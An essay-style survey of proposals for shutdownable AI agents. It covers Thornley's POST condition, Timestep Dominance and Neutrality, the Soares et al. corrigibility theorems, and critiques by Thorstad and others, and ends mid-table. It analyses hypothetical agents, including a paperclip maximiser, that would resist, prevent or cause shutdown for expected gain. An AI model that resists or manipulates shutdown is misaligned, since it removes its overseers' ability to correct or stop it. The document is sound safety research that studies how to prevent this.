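# Timestep dominance and random choice between trajectory lengths in proposals for shutdownable agents

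## What is the shutdown problem, and what does it mean to lack a preference?

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that is capable enough to be useful but still lets people turn it off. It is a problem in AI safety, though much of the recent work on it draws on decision theory, a field of philosophy and economics that studies how agents choose under uncertainty. Since 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, later with co-authors, has developed a proposed solution, which is to train the agent to have no preference about how long it runs while keeping its preferences about what it achieves in that time. A dominance principle (Timestep Dominance in 2024, Neutrality from 2025) is meant to ensure that an agent without this preference never gives anything up to hasten or delay its own shutdown. Training rewards the agent for choosing at random between shorter and longer runs.

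Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its first formal treatment. They called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as corrections, and they used a shutdown button as a small model of correction in general. Their list of requirements has five items, one of which is that any new agents the agent builds must obey shutdown commands too. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, works with a shorter list. The task is to design an agent that

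1. shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button,
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues goals competently.

Without the third item, an inert object such as a brick would solve the problem. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is also easy to shut down, because it does not know that this is possible and cannot prevent it. The difficulty starts with agents that know they can be shut down and are able to resist, because an agent can achieve many goals better if it keeps running. Thornley cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

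Soares and colleagues took the ban on causing the button press seriously because an agent that wants its button pressed, and cannot press it, might do harm on purpose so that people will. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the ban in an otherwise independent formulation, in which the agent must neither block nor force the activation of the shutdown mechanism. The philosopher David Thorstad leaves the ban out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He allows the agent to encourage a shutdown request, because that could be the right behaviour when its own actions are heading for a catastrophe.

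Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, thinks developers should try to train agents to do what people want and, as a fallback, to dislike resisting shutdown. But he expects that both could fail, partly because each target depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying its user, and no short formula separates the two cases. He therefore looks for a much simpler condition on the agent's preferences that would keep the agent shutdownable even if its goals turn out wrong.

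### Trajectories and lotteries

A trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent, defined formally as a sequence of state-action pairs, each marking one timestep. If an agent makes paperclips, ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ is a trajectory in which it makes 5 paperclips at the first timestep, 4 at the second, and shuts down at the third. Thornley does not count the shutdown toward a trajectory's length, so this one has length 2. Two trajectories are same-length if the agent shuts down after the same number of timesteps in both.

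Agents seldom know which trajectory an action will lead to, so they choose between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own, not objective chances. One action might give ⟨5, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.6 and ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.4. Another might give the same two trajectories with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. These are same-length lotteries because both give positive probability to lengths 1 and 2 only, even though the second makes early shutdown much more likely. A third action that leads to length 1 for certain would not be a same-length lottery with either of them, because it gives no probability to length 2.

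### Preference as a pattern of choice

Thornley uses "preference" in a behavioural sense. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would always choose X when the options are X and Y. It lacks a preference between them if and only if it would choose at random, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y. The definition doesn't specify the odds, or whether the agent feels or values anything. Thornley doesn't claim that this is the word's ordinary meaning, and he is willing to treat it as a technical term for the behaviour that matters to anyone trying to shut the agent down.

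Some other writers use a different convention, on which an agent that lacks a preference sticks with whatever it already has. Thornley objects that some choices have no obvious status quo. His own convention is also practical for his purposes, since a developer can observe and reward random choice.

An agent can lack a preference in two ways, and the proposal depends on telling them apart. One is indifference, which any improvement or worsening of either option breaks. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, a 2024 online post that shares its main title with the journal article, gives the example of two envelopes holding three dollar bills each. You would take either, but if one held an extra dollar, you would always take that one.

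The other kind is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists through at least some improvement or worsening of an option. Thornley later illustrates this with ice cream. On Monday the shop has pistachio and plain mint, and you pick at random. On Tuesday it has pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and you still pick at random. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and you reliably choose mint with chips over plain mint. You therefore prefer mint with chips to plain mint, but adding the chips did not make you prefer the mint to pistachio. If you had been indifferent between pistachio and plain mint on Monday, you would have reliably chosen mint with chips on Tuesday.

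An agent's preferences are complete if every lack of preference is indifference, and incomplete if it has any preferential gaps. On the behavioural definition, anyone who chooses as described over those three days has a gap, though some philosophers doubt that people's tastes really work this way.

### Why complete preferences leave no room for error

Soares and colleagues studied an agent that maximises expected utility, the most familiar kind of agent with complete preferences. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent's utility comes from its ordinary goal unless the programmers press the button, in which case it gets a fixed payoff, c, for shutting down. The agent has an incentive to prevent the press if c is too low (their first theorem) and to cause it if c is too high (their second).

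Their proof gives the threshold. Take an action that makes a press less likely at some cost to the agent's ordinary goal. Let v be the utility the agent gets from that action if nobody presses, χ the cost relative to behaving normally, p the probability that nobody presses if the agent behaves normally, and δ the amount by which the action raises that probability. Preventing the press pays whenever

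c < v − pχ/δ.

As an invented example, suppose normal behaviour yields 10 if nobody presses the button, and the odds of a press are even. Suppose also that the agent can raise the chance of no press from 0.5 to 0.9 by reducing its no-press payoff by 1. It will do so if the payoff for a press is below 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 7.75. If it can also make a press 90 percent likely with the same reduction, it will do that for any payoff above 10.25. The safe range between these thresholds narrows as the reduction shrinks, until only 10 is left. Soares and colleagues recommend this value for their toy case, setting the payoff for a press to the exact amount of utility available when nobody presses. But if the agent finds a better plan that would yield 14 if nobody presses, and the payoff for a press stays at 10, the lower threshold rises to 11.75 and the agent acts to prevent the press.

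Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, proposed a correcting term that keeps readjusting the payoff so that the agent stays indifferent. Thornley sees some promise in this, but notes that Soares and colleagues themselves found several ways such agents fail to be shutdownable.

Thornley's own theorems cover a wider class of agents, including many that do not maximise expected utility. The first connects preferences to actions. It concerns a situation where the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it, and where these actions affect only the probability of a press. Given six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. The proof relies mainly on the condition that an agent which prefers X to Y also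 prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y. A more contentious condition is that the agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

This matters because Thornley's Second Theorem gives reason to think that useful agents will usually have a preference about the button. The theorem assumes that preferences are complete, that they are transitive (an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z), and that they do not depend on which other options are available. The 2024 post has a version that needs only three trajectories. It compares a short trajectory, *s*, with two long ones, *l*₁ and *l*₂, where the agent prefers *l*₂ to *l*₁. A useful agent must have some preference of this kind. If the agent lacks a preference between *s* and *l*₁, completeness implies that it is indifferent between them, so by transitivity it prefers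 *l*₂ to *s*. If it instead lacks a preference between *s* and *l*₂, the same reasoning implies that it prefers *s* to *l*₁. Either way, it has a preference between the short trajectory and one of the long ones.

The problem gets worse with more trajectories. In Thornley's example, an agent with complete preferences can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. If it always prefers more facts within runs of the same length, there are 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, and it can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down. Thornley later described this as a knife edge, because complete preferences allow neutrality between a short and a long run only when the two are exactly balanced, and any improvement to either one creates a preference.

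Thornley's Third Theorem shows that an agent may interfere even at a loss to itself, although such a loss deterred the agent in the band between 7.75 and 10.25. Suppose the agent is at least minimally patient, meaning that in some case it would give up a little now for more later. Suppose also that, in that case, it prefers continuing to shutting down. It then prefers continuing with a small loss now and a larger gain later to continuing with neither, and it prefers continuing with neither to shutting down. By transitivity, it will accept the early loss to avoid the shutdown. More patient agents accept larger losses, and patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

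Thorstad argues that the First Theorem, taken alone, is weak evidence that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down, because it describes what the agent prefers before anyone has asked it to do anything. He compares the agent to his dog, who prefers eating something foul off the pavement to not eating it, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request is a sign that carrying on may have very bad results, and an agent that cares at all about those results may come to favour stopping. After such a request, an agent that respects human wishes will also not be indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions. This is a fair objection to treating the First Theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't affect the Second Theorem, which concerns the logic of complete preferences and has nothing to do with requests. The objection also relies on the agent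 caring about what people want, which Thornley's proposal tries not to rely on.

Thornley draws an engineering lesson from the theorems that does not require a forecast. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so we can look for a condition that a useful agent could do without. He chooses completeness. John Wentworth had similarly argued in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* that the behaviour people want from a shutdownable agent implies incomplete preferences. Thornley agreed in the comments, though he was more optimistic than Wentworth that such preferences would stay incomplete.

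### Preferences only between same-length trajectories

The condition that Thornley proposes is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two clauses:

1. When two trajectories have the same length, the agent in many cases prefers one of them to the other.
2. When two trajectories differ in length, the agent never prefers either of them.

With two short trajectories and two long ones, the structure looks like this, where ≻ stands for "preferred to":

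```
short:    s₁ = ⟨2, shutdown⟩       ≻    s₂ = ⟨1, shutdown⟩

          (no preference between any s and any l)

long:     l₁ = ⟨2, 2, shutdown⟩    ≻    l₂ = ⟨0, 1, shutdown⟩
```

Four trajectories make six pairs. The agent has a preference in the two pairs whose trajectories are in the same row, and chooses at random in the four that take one trajectory from each row.

No single utility function can represent this pattern. Suppose there were a function *u* such that the agent prefers one trajectory to another exactly when the first has the higher utility. The agent has no preference between *s*₁ and *l*₁, or between *s*₁ and *l*₂, so *u*(*s*₁) = *u*(*l*₁) and *u*(*s*₁) = *u*(*l*₂), and therefore *u*(*l*₁) = *u*(*l*₂). But the agent prefers *l*₁ to *l*₂, which requires *u*(*l*₁) > *u*(*l*₂). This contradiction rules out a single utility function, but the agent can still make its choices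 as easily as the ones in the ice cream shop. Two utility functions, one for short trajectories and one for long, can represent the pattern as long as utilities from one are not compared with utilities from the other.

POST requires larger gaps than people ordinarily have. Thornley says he would always take the pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint, so a big enough change closes his gap. For an agent that satisfies POST, no change is big enough to create a preference between trajectories of different lengths. It would still pick at random between ⟨2, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 1000000, shutdown⟩. Thornley sees no reason why a gap should have a maximum size, and the extremity is an advantage for his purposes. The Second Theorem relies on an improvement to a long trajectory creating a preference against a short one, which never happens for this agent.

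The first clause is much more permissive. Thornley argues that it does not matter for shutdown whether the agent, within a given length, prefers more money in its user's bank account or more paperclips. Because the developer only has to produce random choice between lengths, Thornley expects POST to be easier to train than obedience or a dislike of resisting shutdown.

POST does not settle how the agent behaves under uncertainty. Its two clauses are about trajectories, but an agent acting in the world chooses between lotteries over trajectories, and nearly all of these leave some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley needs the dominance principle for those choices.

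### The names

The literature uses two sets of names for these ideas. Thornley first called his plan the Incomplete Preferences Proposal (IPP). Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* discussed it under nearly that name in 2023, and the 2024 post uses the name throughout. A later revision of that post, still titled *The Shutdown Problem*, calls the plan the POST-Agents Proposal and carries a notice that newer work has superseded it. In the 2025 paper, Thornley writes of the old name, "This was a terrible name". He says that it was a mouthful, that people commonly misunderstand incomplete preferences, and that it was misleading about the finished product, since in his view these agents' preferences are complete in deployment, where all the options are same-length lotteries.

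The dominance principle's name also changed at about the same time, and its content changed slightly. The 2024 post calls it Timestep Dominance. The 2025 paper instead uses Neutrality, which applies only to same-length lotteries and which Thornley describes as a similar condition.

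## What does timestep dominance require, and why would it stop an agent from resisting?

Timestep Dominance compares two actions separately at each possible shutdown time, regardless of how likely each time is. To define it exactly, Thornley assumes that a number, called a utility, can measure how far the agent achieves its goals at each timestep. A trajectory's sum-total utility is the sum of its utilities before shutdown. If the agent gets 6 at the first timestep and 2 at the second and then shuts down, the total is 8. A lottery with a 50% chance of that trajectory and a 50% chance of one with a total of 4 has an expected total of 6.

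To compare two actions given a particular shutdown time, we take the lottery that each action yields, keep only the trajectories in which the agent shuts down at that time, and scale up their probabilities proportionally so that they add to 1. For example, suppose an action gives ⟨4, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.3, ⟨0, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.1 and ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.6. Given shutdown at timestep 2, the agent gets 4 with probability 0.75 and 0 with probability 0.25, so the expected total is 3. The whole principle depends on the fact that the overall 0.4 chance of shutting down at timestep 2 does not affect this total.

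In the 2024 definition, lottery X timestep-dominates lottery Y if and only if

1. given shutdown at any timestep, X has at least as great an expected total as Y, and
2. given shutdown at some timestep, X has a greater expected total than Y.

An agent satisfies the Timestep Dominance Principle if it prefers X to Y whenever X timestep-dominates Y.

The 2025 condition, Neutrality, covers any two lotteries X and Y that meet three requirements:

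1. X and Y are same-length lotteries, meaning that they give positive probability to all the same trajectory lengths.
2. Given at least one of those lengths, the agent prefers X to Y.
3. Given each of those lengths, the agent weakly prefers X to Y, which means that it either prefers X or is indifferent.

A neutral agent reliably chooses X over Y whenever all three hold.

In 2025, Thornley moved the first requirement into the definition itself from a footnote to the 2024 definition. Both lotteries must give positive probability to shutdown at the same timesteps. Without this requirement, the comparison can be undefined. For example, if X is certain to lead to shutdown at timestep 2, then what X yields given shutdown at timestep 3 is undefined.

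Neutrality also refers to the agent's preferences, whereas the 2024 definition refers to expected totals. The same 2024 footnote includes this more general version as well. It lets the agent rank lotteries within a given length in ways other than by expected total, for example by being averse to risk. Thornley counts this flexibility as an advantage.

A still earlier version was called Timestep Near-Dominance. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen says the original proposal relied heavily on it. He roughly describes it as requiring, among other things, that the agent not mind shifts of probability between trajectories with different shutdown times. Timestep Dominance is narrower because it concerns only shifts that also involve some loss of utility. If an action moves probability from early shutdown to late shutdown and changes nothing else, neither option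 dominates the other, so the principle rules out neither.

### Why the options share their lengths

An agent that satisfies POST chooses at random between a short trajectory and a long one. This might seem to imply that it would also choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, which would be bad.

Thornley answers that agents acting in the wider world will not face choices of that kind. Suppose resisting shutdown brings a 1 percent chance of shutdown at timestep 1 and a 99 percent chance at timestep 2, while allowing it reverses those odds. Both options leave both shutdown times possible, so they are same-length lotteries, and POST does not call for a random choice between them.

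He argues that a competent agent's options will always be like this. Imagine an agent that takes some action and then gives zero probability to running for exactly ten timesteps. If it updates its beliefs by conditioning on evidence, no later observation can raise that probability above zero, not even God announcing that it will run for ten timesteps. It might also accept a bet in which it would lose everything if it ran for ten timesteps and gain nothing otherwise. A competent agent wouldn't do these things, so it must give every length a nonzero probability, whatever action it takes.

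The argument seems sound for an agent that holds definite probabilities and updates them in the standard way. But it requires the agent to have beliefs about what would happen given trajectory lengths that it considers extremely unlikely.

### The paperclip example

Suppose that training has gone wrong and the agent cares only about making paperclips. It knows that people want to shut it down. It can allow this, or it can resist at a cost of one paperclip at the first timestep. If it is still running at the second timestep, it makes two paperclips either way. Thornley gives the options these totals and probabilities:

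| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs for 1 timestep | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| Agent runs for 2 timesteps | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |
| Expected total | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips will resist. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. If the run lasts one timestep, Allow yields 1 paperclip and Resist yields 0. If it lasts two, Allow yields 3 and Resist yields 2. Each comparison is between same-length lotteries, and Allow is better in both, so the agent reliably chooses Allow.

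Resisting yields one paperclip fewer in each row, but it also moves 0.8 of the probability from the short run to the long run. Under Allow, the long run yields two more paperclips than the short one, so this shift is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 paperclips. Subtracting the loss of 1 gives resisting its advantage of 0.6. Under Neutrality, only the loss counts, because the shift in probability is left out of the comparison.

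For the same reason, making the second timestep more valuable makes no difference. If it were worth 1,000 paperclips instead of 2, the expected totals would be 101 for Allow and 900 for Resist. But given each trajectory length, Allow would still yield exactly one more paperclip than Resist, so the neutral agent would still choose it. By contrast, the expected utility maximisers that Soares and colleagues studied left the button alone only while interfering lost them more utility than it gained. Choosing this way also removes the worry in Thornley's Third Theorem that patient agents will accept a loss now for the sake of a longer run.

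An action that gave up a paperclip to make *early* shutdown more likely would also be worse in every row, so a neutral agent wouldn't take it.

### Why resisting nearly always costs something

The example had a cost built in, and without one Neutrality would have nothing to say. The general argument therefore needs a claim about the world, which Thornley calls Resisting Shutdown is Costly, or ReSIC. It is true in a situation if, for each available way of resisting, there is an available way of allowing shutdown such that

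1. the two are same-length lotteries,
2. given at least one length with positive probability, the agent prefers allowing, and
3. given each such length, the agent weakly prefers allowing.

These are the three requirements of Neutrality, with allowing shutdown as X and resisting it as Y. So where ReSIC holds, a neutral agent with one way of resisting shutdown and one way of allowing it will allow it. If the agent has more than two options, it needs an additional rule for choosing between them.

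The argument requires only one better alternative for each way of resisting shutdown. ReSIC does not imply that every way of allowing shutdown is better than every way of resisting it. For example, an agent could allow shutdown and waste the day, and it might prefer this less than an act of resistance that used few resources.

Thornley argues that resisting shutdown always uses at least a little time, energy or computing power, and that in almost all situations the agent cannot also spend those resources directly on what it values. The alternative is to do everything else the same but put those resources into making paperclips. The agent then ends up with more paperclips given some length, and at least as many given every other length.

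The 2024 post claimed that some way of not resisting timestep-dominates each way of resisting "in all cases". The later paper weakens this to "almost always" and discusses exceptions, such as an agent that blocks its button by accident.

Timestep dominance can rule out resisting even if the loss from resisting is arbitrarily small and occurs at only one length. But resisting must not bring a benefit at any length, however improbable, because Neutrality doesn't let the agent weigh a loss at one length against a gain at another. The resource argument directly supports the existence of a loss, but it supports the absence of a benefit only if resisting does nothing for the agent except change when it shuts down. The argument also assumes that the agent does not value acts of resistance for their own sake, which Thornley says is the one sort of preference that developers must avoid.

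Developers could also make resistance more costly by arranging for it to use up more of the agent's resources, or by pledging not to support or trade with agents that they catch resisting. They could also train the agent to dislike resisting. To stop an ordinary maximiser from resisting, this aversion would have to outweigh everything the agent could gain from a longer run. For a neutral agent, Thornley notes, even a weak and patchy aversion adds some cost and so makes ReSIC true in more situations.

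### Whose probabilities count?

What an action yields given a certain trajectory length depends on which probabilities are used. A reviewer in the comments on Thornley's 2024 post asked whether these are the agent's own beliefs or the true facts about its environment, and saw problems with both. Using the agent's beliefs would make the principle harder to train, and those beliefs might not even be coherent. Using the facts would often leave the agent unsure whether one action timestep-dominates another, which might cripple it more. The reviewer suspected, but was not certain, that the two readings would have similar results for shutdown.

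Thornley replied that he means the agent's own beliefs. He thinks trainers can work with these without knowing them in detail. They can present the agent with choices in which one option actually spends resources only to shift the time of shutdown, and give it less reward for taking that option. A capable agent will believe that resisting uses resources and that it cannot spend the same resources twice, because it needs beliefs like these to do well in training. Options that are actually worse will then also be worse according to the agent's beliefs.

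This is a good answer to how to choose training examples, but it does not make the two readings equivalent once training is over. Suppose an agent could cover its shutdown button with a robot arm that it believes is idle and uses no resources, when the arm actually drains a battery that the paperclip machine needs. Leaving the arm alone is better given the battery drain, but the agent believes the two options are equally good at every trajectory length, so Neutrality does not require it to choose either one. If the agent wrongly believed that covering the button would also produce an extra paperclip at every length, Neutrality would require it to cover the button. The principle therefore protects people only where the agent is roughly right about what it would lose by resisting.

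The reviewer raised a related difficulty. An agent considering something outrageous has to ask how things would go if people saw what it did and still left it running. This may be very unlikely, but it gets no less weight for that, because the comparison ignores the probability of each trajectory length. Some of the beliefs that determine whether an agent resists will therefore be about situations that almost never occur and that training will rarely have tested.

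### Is this a known fallacy?

Decision theorists have long warned against reasoning of the form "whatever happens, I'm better off doing this". Thornley discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether you return to an intact windshield or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the money. It doesn't follow that you should refuse, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely.

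Thorstad makes the same charge by comparing the agent's reasoning to a flawed argument for not paying your taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money. The argument ignores that paying lowers your chance of going to jail. Thorstad says that an agent reasons in much the same way if it gets top marks on two measures from the training experiments, one for how random its choice of trajectory length is and one for how well it does given that length. It collects as many coins as it can in whatever time it has, without considering that it could press a button to get more time.

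Allow and Resist have the same structure as the windshield case. Suppose a new windshield costs $300, and the chance of a smashed one is 0.9 if you refuse to pay and 0.1 if you pay. Paying then has an expected cost of 10 + 0.1 × 300 = $40, against $270 for refusing. You lose the $10 whether or not the windshield is smashed, but moving 0.8 of the probability from smashed to intact saves you an expected $240. In the paperclip case, the agent that resists loses one paperclip whether the run is short or long, and moving 0.8 of the probability to the longer run is worth 1.6 paperclips.

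Thornley replies that the windshield argument fails because it relies on a preference that his agent lacks. You would rather have paid and have an intact windshield than not have paid and have a smashed one. The agent would similarly have to prefer ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ to ⟨1, shutdown⟩. These trajectories have different lengths, so an agent that satisfies POST has no preference between them.

We can test this by removing the preference from the windshield case. If you didn't care whether your windshield was smashed, the $240 saving would disappear, and paying the $10 would be a waste. The agent's figure of 1.6 came from subtracting the total for a short run from the total for a long one. An agent that satisfies POST has no common scale for the two lengths, so it has no use for that subtraction or for the expected totals of 1.8 and 1.2.

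A neutral agent would not make the mistake in Joyce's own case. Suppose it wants to save its owner money, and neither the payment nor the windshield affects when it shuts down. Conditional on each trajectory length, paying costs $40 in expectation and refusing costs $270, so the agent pays. It reasons by dominance only about how long it will run and weighs all other risks in the usual way. It would also pay its taxes if the penalty for not paying were jail and jail only interrupted its work. If the penalty were shutdown, it would ignore how paying affects its chances of being shut down, but the proposal is meant to rule out agents that spend money to avoid shutdown.

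The reply therefore succeeds against the charge that the agent is making a mistake by its own standards. It does not address Thorstad's further complaint that the agent *ought* to prefer some longer runs because it could do more good in them, and that it will perform worse without this preference.

The reply also doesn't show that the agent would choose Allow. It removes the agent's reason to choose Resist, but an agent that cannot compare short runs with long ones might also have no preference between Allow and Resist, in which case it would pick one at random. It might lack this preference because one natural way to fill in its missing preferences is to count every paperclip equally regardless of run length, which would favor Resist. To make the agent reliably choose Allow, we need a principle for how it should treat the *chances* of outcomes between which it has no preference, and POST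 alone does not contain one.

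## Does timestep dominance follow from the missing preferences alone?

The missing preferences are necessary for timestep dominance but not sufficient. An agent can satisfy POST, along with several principles that decision theorists widely accept, and still choose at random between allowing shutdown and using resources to resist it. Petersen wrote in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an early version of the dominance principle holds in general only if the agent has preferential gaps between trajectories with different shutdown times.

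### Asking every completion

Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) reports that most later work on uncertain choices without that axiom represents an agent by a set of utility functions instead of just one. We can think of each function as a completion, which keeps all of the agent's preferences and fills every gap in them. The natural rule, unanimity, is then that the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y if and only if X has the greater expected utility on every completion.

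To apply this rule to POST, we need to know what the completions look like. Suppose that within each length *n* the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function uₙ. A completion has to preserve those rankings, so for trajectories of length *n* it can differ from uₙ only in its unit and its zero point:

u(t) = aₙuₙ(t) + bₙ, where aₙ > 0.

POST puts no other limit on these numbers. We can read bₙ as a bonus for running exactly *n* timesteps. Since the agent has no preference between lengths, any set of bonuses is an acceptable way to complete its preferences.

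Let pₙ and qₙ be the probabilities that X and Y give to length *n*, and let Uₙ(X) and Uₙ(Y) be their expected values of uₙ given that length. On any one completion, the expected utility of X minus that of Y is

Σ aₙ[pₙUₙ(X) − qₙUₙ(Y)] + Σ bₙ(pₙ − qₙ).

If X and Y differ in how probable they make some length, then there is a length that X makes more probable than Y does. With a large enough bonus for that length, X comes out ahead. With a large enough penalty, Y does. The completions can therefore agree only if X and Y give every length the same probability. In that case the bonuses cancel, and what remains is

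Σ aₙpₙ[Uₙ(X) − Uₙ(Y)].

This is positive for all positive aₙ exactly when X is at least as good as Y given each length and better given at least one.

Unanimity thus yields Neutrality for lotteries with identical length probabilities, and doesn't rank any others. It would stop the agent from throwing away a paperclip for no reason, but an agent that resists shutdown does so to change the length probabilities. In the paperclip example, with the units unchanged, Allow's expected utility minus Resist's is −0.6 + 0.8(b₁ − b₂). Completions that count every paperclip equally rank Resist higher, and completions that give the short run a bonus of more than 0.75 paperclips relative to the long run rank Allow higher. The agent therefore has no preference between Allow and Resist, so it sometimes resists.

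Stochastic Dominance is a weaker and less contested principle, but it doesn't help. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) counts it among the most widely accepted principles in normative decision theory. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as great a chance of something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome a greater chance. Allow gives a 0.9 chance of something at least as good as ⟨0, shutdown⟩, while Resist gives a 0.1 chance. For ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩, the chances are reversed, so neither lottery dominates the other. The same is true of any two lotteries that differ in their length probabilities.

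### Lotteries that share no lengths

Thornley takes a different route. He starts with pairs of lotteries that have no lengths in common, such as one that leads to a run of 1 or 2 timesteps and another that leads to a run of 3 or 4. To get from POST to a claim about such lotteries, he uses a condition that he takes from Lederman and from Tarsney and colleagues:

**Negative Dominance.** If the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, then it prefers some possible trajectory of X to some possible trajectory of Y.

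If no possible trajectory of X has the same length as any possible trajectory of Y, then by POST the agent has no preference between any trajectory of X and any trajectory of Y. By Negative Dominance, it therefore has no preference between X and Y.

Negative Dominance is appealing because anyone who takes a lottery ends up with just one of its outcomes. Lederman illustrates this with a consumer who has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, and likewise for trading two apples for four oranges. Suppose she is offered a fair coin toss between the two trades. She will end up with one trade or the other, and she prefers neither to what she already has. This counts against preferring the toss, even though on average it would gain her one apple and one orange, which she would like.

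Lederman proves that this comes from a general conflict. When preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, the axiom that a preference between two lotteries stays the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. He gives up Independence and shows that a theory with Negative Dominance and a weaker form of Independence is consistent.

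An agent that satisfies POST doesn't face this conflict. The conflict arises when two options that fall in a gap can average out to something the agent clearly likes, as the two fruit trades do. The gaps in POST are too large for that, because no mixture of trajectories of other lengths beats a given trajectory on every completion. An agent that follows the unanimity rule therefore satisfies both Negative Dominance and Independence.

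Tarsney and colleagues raise a different problem for Negative Dominance. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and would remain so if the artist's life were slightly better. A fair coin will decide the careers of two people. In Lottery 1, the coin decides which of them becomes an artist and which a banker. In Lottery 2, heads makes both of them artists with slightly better lives, and tails makes both of them bankers. Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but the artist's life is slightly better in Lottery 2, so Lottery 2 seems better for everybody. Yet no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1, so Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 is not better. Tarsney and colleagues use this conflict to argue against incomparability altogether, and say that people who want to keep incomparability would most naturally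 reject Negative Dominance.

This is a serious challenge to Negative Dominance as a principle of ethics, but a much weaker one here, because the conflict depends on assessing two people's prospects separately before combining them. Thornley's agent has one ranking of trajectories, and the gaps in that ranking come only from differences in length. Thornley also notes that developers could use the method that trains POST to train the agent directly to lack preferences between lotteries of different lengths. They would then not need Negative Dominance.

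In the paperclip example, Negative Dominance also rules out a preference for Resist. To prefer Resist to Allow, the agent would have to prefer some possible trajectory of Resist to some possible trajectory of Allow. It doesn't, because Resist yields one paperclip fewer in both the short run and the long run. So the agent either prefers Allow or picks at random. But if Resist has even a tiny chance of yielding 4 paperclips in a long run, the agent prefers that trajectory to Allow's long run, which yields 3, and Negative Dominance no longer rules out a preference for Resist. In realistic choices, each option nearly always has some possible trajectory that the agent prefers to one of the other's.

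### Paying to change the odds

The derivation of timestep dominance relies mostly on a condition called "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts" (ILPACS). Roughly, if an agent has no preference between some lotteries, it prefers not to give anything up to shift probability between them.

Thornley introduces it with an example in which an ice cream shop is giving away free cones. You spin a wheel to decide which of five flavours you get, and you have no preference between any of them. The server offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice for a dollar, though he can't reduce any flavour's chance to zero. Thornley claims that you will reliably turn him down. You would also turn him down if you had to pay the dollar only when a certain flavour came up, or if you had to accept a blander version of some flavour instead of paying. He thinks this holds whether or not your preferences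 over flavours are complete.

The precise condition concerns two lotteries, X and Y, which we can each break into the same number of parts:

- X gives X₁ with probability p₁, X₂ with probability p₂, and so on.
- Y gives Y₁ with probability q₁, Y₂ with probability q₂, and so on.

All these probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has no preference between any of the parts of X, weakly prefers each part of X to its counterpart in Y, and strictly prefers at least one part of X to its counterpart. ILPACS then implies that the agent prefers X to Y, no matter how the probabilities in X differ from those in Y.

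The derivation of Neutrality starts with any two lotteries X and Y that meet its three requirements, and splits each by length. X₁ is what X yields given the shortest possible length, X₂ is what it yields given the next shortest, and so on, and likewise for Y. One requirement is that both lotteries give positive probability to the same lengths, so their parts match up one to one. No two parts of X share a length, so the agent has no preference between them. By the other two requirements, each part of X is at least as good as its counterpart in Y, and one is better. All the conditions of ILPACS hold, so the agent prefers X to Y, and on the behavioural definition of preference it reliably chooses X.

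In the paperclip example, each option's parts are its short run and its long run, so ILPACS implies that the agent prefers Allow, however much Resist changes the odds of each.

ILPACS is a theorem for an agent that maximises expected utility. If the agent is indifferent between all the parts of X, they all have the same expected utility, *v*. Each part of Y has an expected utility of at most *v*, and one has less, so any weighted average of them is below *v*. With preferential gaps there is no shared *v*, and ILPACS becomes an extra assumption. This assumption is substantial, because an agent that follows the unanimity rule satisfies POST, Negative Dominance, Stochastic Dominance and Independence, and has no cyclic preferences, but has no preference between Allow and Resist.

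ILPACS is also too strong as Thornley states it, because the parts may themselves be mixtures of short and long runs. Consider four lotteries, with the number of paperclips that each one yields:

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| G | 10 (probability 0.5) | 0 (probability 0.5) |
| H | 0 (probability 0.5) | 10 (probability 0.5) |
| G⁻ | 9 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) |
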